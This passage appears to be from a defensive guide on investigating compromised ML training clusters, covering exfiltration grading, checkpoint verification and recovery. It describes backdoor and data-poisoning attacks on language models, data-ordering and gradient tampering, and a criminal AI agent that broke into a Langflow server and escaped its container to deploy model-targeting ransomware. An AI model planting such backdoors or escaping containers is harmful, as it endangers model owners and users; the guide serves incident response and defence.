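| Reachable | Permissions in force during the takeover | Permissions the attacker added and later removed |
| Read | Storage access logs, job history, records of secrets opened | Data copied from a worker's memory; direct access to etcd |
| Copied out | Egress volumes by destination, cloud records of copies between accounts, use of a stolen credential from outside | Small files; exits that nobody monitors |

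Job history can link a read to the program that made it, but the coordinator usually keeps that history, so an attacker could have edited it. Copies sent to another system as the events happened are more reliable. Elastic recommends combining records from the machines with the Kubernetes audit log and the cloud provider's log. The machine records can show a program collecting credentials, and the two logs can show someone using them.

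An attacker's program often runs under a legitimate job's account, so the account name in a log is weak evidence of who read the data. Comparing how much data the job should have read with how much the account did read can help. For example, a job that is 60% of the way through its first pass over a 2 TB dataset should have read about 1.2 TB. If the storage logs show 3.2 TB, and the job didn't restart and no other job used its account, someone has read another 2 TB, the size of the whole dataset.

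Suppose the network records show 40 GB of unexplained traffic to an unknown address. Even if the attacker compressed the text to a quarter of its size, 40 GB could hold only 8% of the 2 TB dataset, but it could hold a 4-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model, which is 35 GB. The assessor should grade the dataset as read and partly copied out. If the logs also show that someone opened the checkpoint, the assessor should assume the model was stolen too.

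These limits hold only if the records cover every exit for the whole period. Missing logs are not evidence that nothing left, because a theft and a quiet day look the same when nobody was recording. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the attacker copied a model, and that complete logs would reveal a theft 90% of the time. If complete logs show nothing, the chance falls to

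$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

If the logs cover only a quarter of the takeover, and a theft was equally likely at any time, the chance of missing one rises from 10% to 77.5%. The estimate then falls only from 50% to about 44%. With no logs, the estimate stays at 50%, though it may need to rise if the attacker deleted them.

The published evidence about Hugging Face supports different grades for different assets.

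| Asset | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the private network | Copied out | The intruder used it from its outside base |
| Four private code repositories | Copied out | OpenAI's account of the downloads |
| Internal database of the dataset service | Read | No changes found; traffic records rule out bulk copying |
| Published software packages | Reachable, with no sign of changes | Files match their expected fingerprints |

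In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach points out that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't rule out data theft. A few hundred database records could easily have gone unnoticed among the intruder's other traffic.

Grades can also change as evidence arrives. According to noze, Hugging Face's July review found no unauthorized changes to its code, but OpenAI later reported that the intruder had changed a private repository. The two companies may have counted different things. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, an assessor should use the worse finding.

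The assessor can skip most of this work for credentials. Replacing a key is usually easier than proving that nobody copied it, so the team should replace every key the attacker could reach. The assessor still has to do this work for patient records and model weights, because they can't be replaced in the same way.

### How a coordinator could alter a training run

An attacker may have stolen the model, altered it, or done both. An attacker who controls a coordinator that can start jobs and write to storage can alter the model in several ways, which leave different traces.

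| What the attacker changes | Possible effect | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Data or its order | The model learns something false, or learns badly | Dataset fingerprints and a record of the examples used in each step |
| Training code | Almost any change, including a hidden behaviour | The code the workers ran and the approved version |
| Settings | Slower learning, or less safety training | The settings used and the approved ones |
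| Gradients | The weights move in a direction the attacker chose | The logged result of a step and a repeat of it |
| Checkpoint | The job resumes from altered weights | The file and a fingerprint recorded earlier |

Small changes to training data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents could plant one in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This backdoor only made the models write gibberish, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a more complicated behaviour. But an assessor who looks only for large changes to a dataset could miss 250 malicious documents.

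The attacker may be able to tamper with training without changing any documents, in which case inspecting the dataset's files would not reveal it. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) showed on small models that changing only the order of the examples could slow learning, or even make a model learn behaviour the attacker had chosen.

One participant can also do a lot of damage without controlling the data. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) studied pipeline-parallel training shared among separate participants, possibly in different places. The attacker controlled one stage (a group of layers) in the middle of the pipeline, without access to the whole model or the dataset, and planted a backdoor activated by a trigger word.

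Adding the trigger word to prompts reduced the share of safe, or "aligned", answers from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after the finished model received further safety training, so a company shouldn't rely on such training to clean a model it suspects. The experiment covered post-training, so it doesn't establish how well such an attack would survive months of training from scratch.

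An attacker who controls a head node that can run code on every worker has at least as much opportunity as that participant. The attacker could take over the same middle stage or alter several stages at once, and could also change the data or the saved checkpoints. They might also be able to falsify the measurements researchers use to monitor training. A coordinator that can't run code on the workers has fewer options, but a parameter server can still change the weights directly.

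### Choosing a checkpoint to return to

If tampering is possible, the safest course is usually to resume from a checkpoint saved before the earliest time the attacker could have got in, which may be long before anyone noticed. Suppose a team detects a takeover on day 30 of a run. The first sign of the attacker is from day 22, but the logs before day 18 are missing. Returning to day 22 loses eight days of training instead of the twelve lost by returning to day 18, but it leaves the team relying on four days of logs that might have missed a careful attacker.

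Even the day 18 checkpoint is safe only if the attacker arrived after the period covered by the missing logs. The team should check other sources for evidence of when the attacker arrived, such as the cloud provider's records or the date a vulnerable service first became reachable. If it finds none, it has to weigh the cost of retraining from an earlier checkpoint against the harm an altered model could do. A team training a small experimental model might reasonably accept a risk that would be unacceptable for a model used in hospitals.

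The team must then confirm that the old checkpoint is unchanged. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change it. If the checkpoint's hash matches one recorded on day 18 and kept where the attacker couldn't alter it, the file is the one the job saved that day. A hash stored beside the checkpoint is much weaker evidence, since an attacker who could change the file could probably replace the hash too.

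A matching hash doesn't show that the model was sound when the job saved it. If the attacker had altered the data on day 15, the day 18 checkpoint would contain the effects of that change and its hash would still match.

The team can also check for tampering by re-running part of the training. They start from one checkpoint on clean machines, use the recorded data, code and settings, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. A match is good evidence that nobody altered the gradients or the weights in between. It doesn't show that the starting checkpoint was sound, and it can't reveal false examples in the recorded dataset, because the re-run would use the same examples.

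Even without tampering, a re-run may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers and worker nodes may add them in a different order each time. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each result rounds back down. Adding 4 and 4 first, then adding 1,000, gives 1,010. Small differences can grow over many steps. Some software can force a fixed order, but this often slows training. Otherwise, the team has to decide how much difference to accept, and an attacker might be able to hide a small change within that margin.

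Repeating a whole run is usually too expensive, so a team may check only part of it. Suppose it divides a run into 100 segments and re-runs ten at random. The chance of picking at least one altered segment is about 90% if the attacker altered 20, but only 10% if the attacker altered one. A better approach is to start with the segments from the suspected takeover and those just before and after it.

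Testing the model's behaviour takes less effort but gives weaker evidence. A failed test can prove that something is wrong, such as a loss of accuracy, but testing can't rule out a backdoor because nobody can try every possible trigger phrase.

### Ransomware aimed at models

Some attackers destroy models instead of stealing or subtly altering them. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack by a criminal operation that uses an AI agent to carry out its break-ins. Sysdig, the security software company where Clark works, named the operation JADEPUFFER. The agent entered a server running Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models, through a flaw that let anyone run code without logging in. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than a year.

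The agent tried to install ransomware, a program that encrypts files so the attacker can demand payment for the key. After its first download failed, it spent less than five and a half minutes writing and correcting scripts until one could escape the container and control the host machine. This worked because the container had access to the software that creates and runs containers.

The ransomware targets about 180 file types, including model checkpoints, training datasets and the indexes that applications use to search documents. It cannot send data out, and Clark found no sign that the attackers copied any data in this session.

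The report doesn't say how many models the attackers encrypted, if any. It mentions that someone had planted text on the server for the agent to find during the earlier attack, so the server may have been a decoy. The case is good evidence that criminals have built a tool for destroying models, but weak evidence of how often they succeed.

Clark estimates that rebuilding a company's fine-tuned model costs $75,000 to $500,000 in computing and engineering time. Sysdig has a commercial interest in a high figure, and the report doesn't show the calculation. The range also doesn't apply to the largest models, which cost far more to train. A model can be backed up like any other file. A company with a recent copy that the attacker couldn't reach loses only the training done since, so Clark's claim that companies often can't restore encrypted models from backups is too broad. A company that has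 lost both the model and the training data, with no copy of either, must rebuild the data before it can retrain.

A captured coordinator could make a ransomware attack much worse by starting it on every worker at once. If the training account can delete old checkpoints, the attacker could destroy those too. Clark recommends keeping copies offline or in storage that doesn't allow changes. Those copies should stay protected for longer than an intruder might go unnoticed. Otherwise the only surviving checkpoint may be one that the attacker had a chance to alter.

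If files are disappearing in a ransomware attack, the team should change the usual order of response and isolate the machines first, because the attack could destroy more checkpoints during any delay. It should preserve the outside logs immediately afterwards and keep the encrypted files in case investigators later obtain the key.
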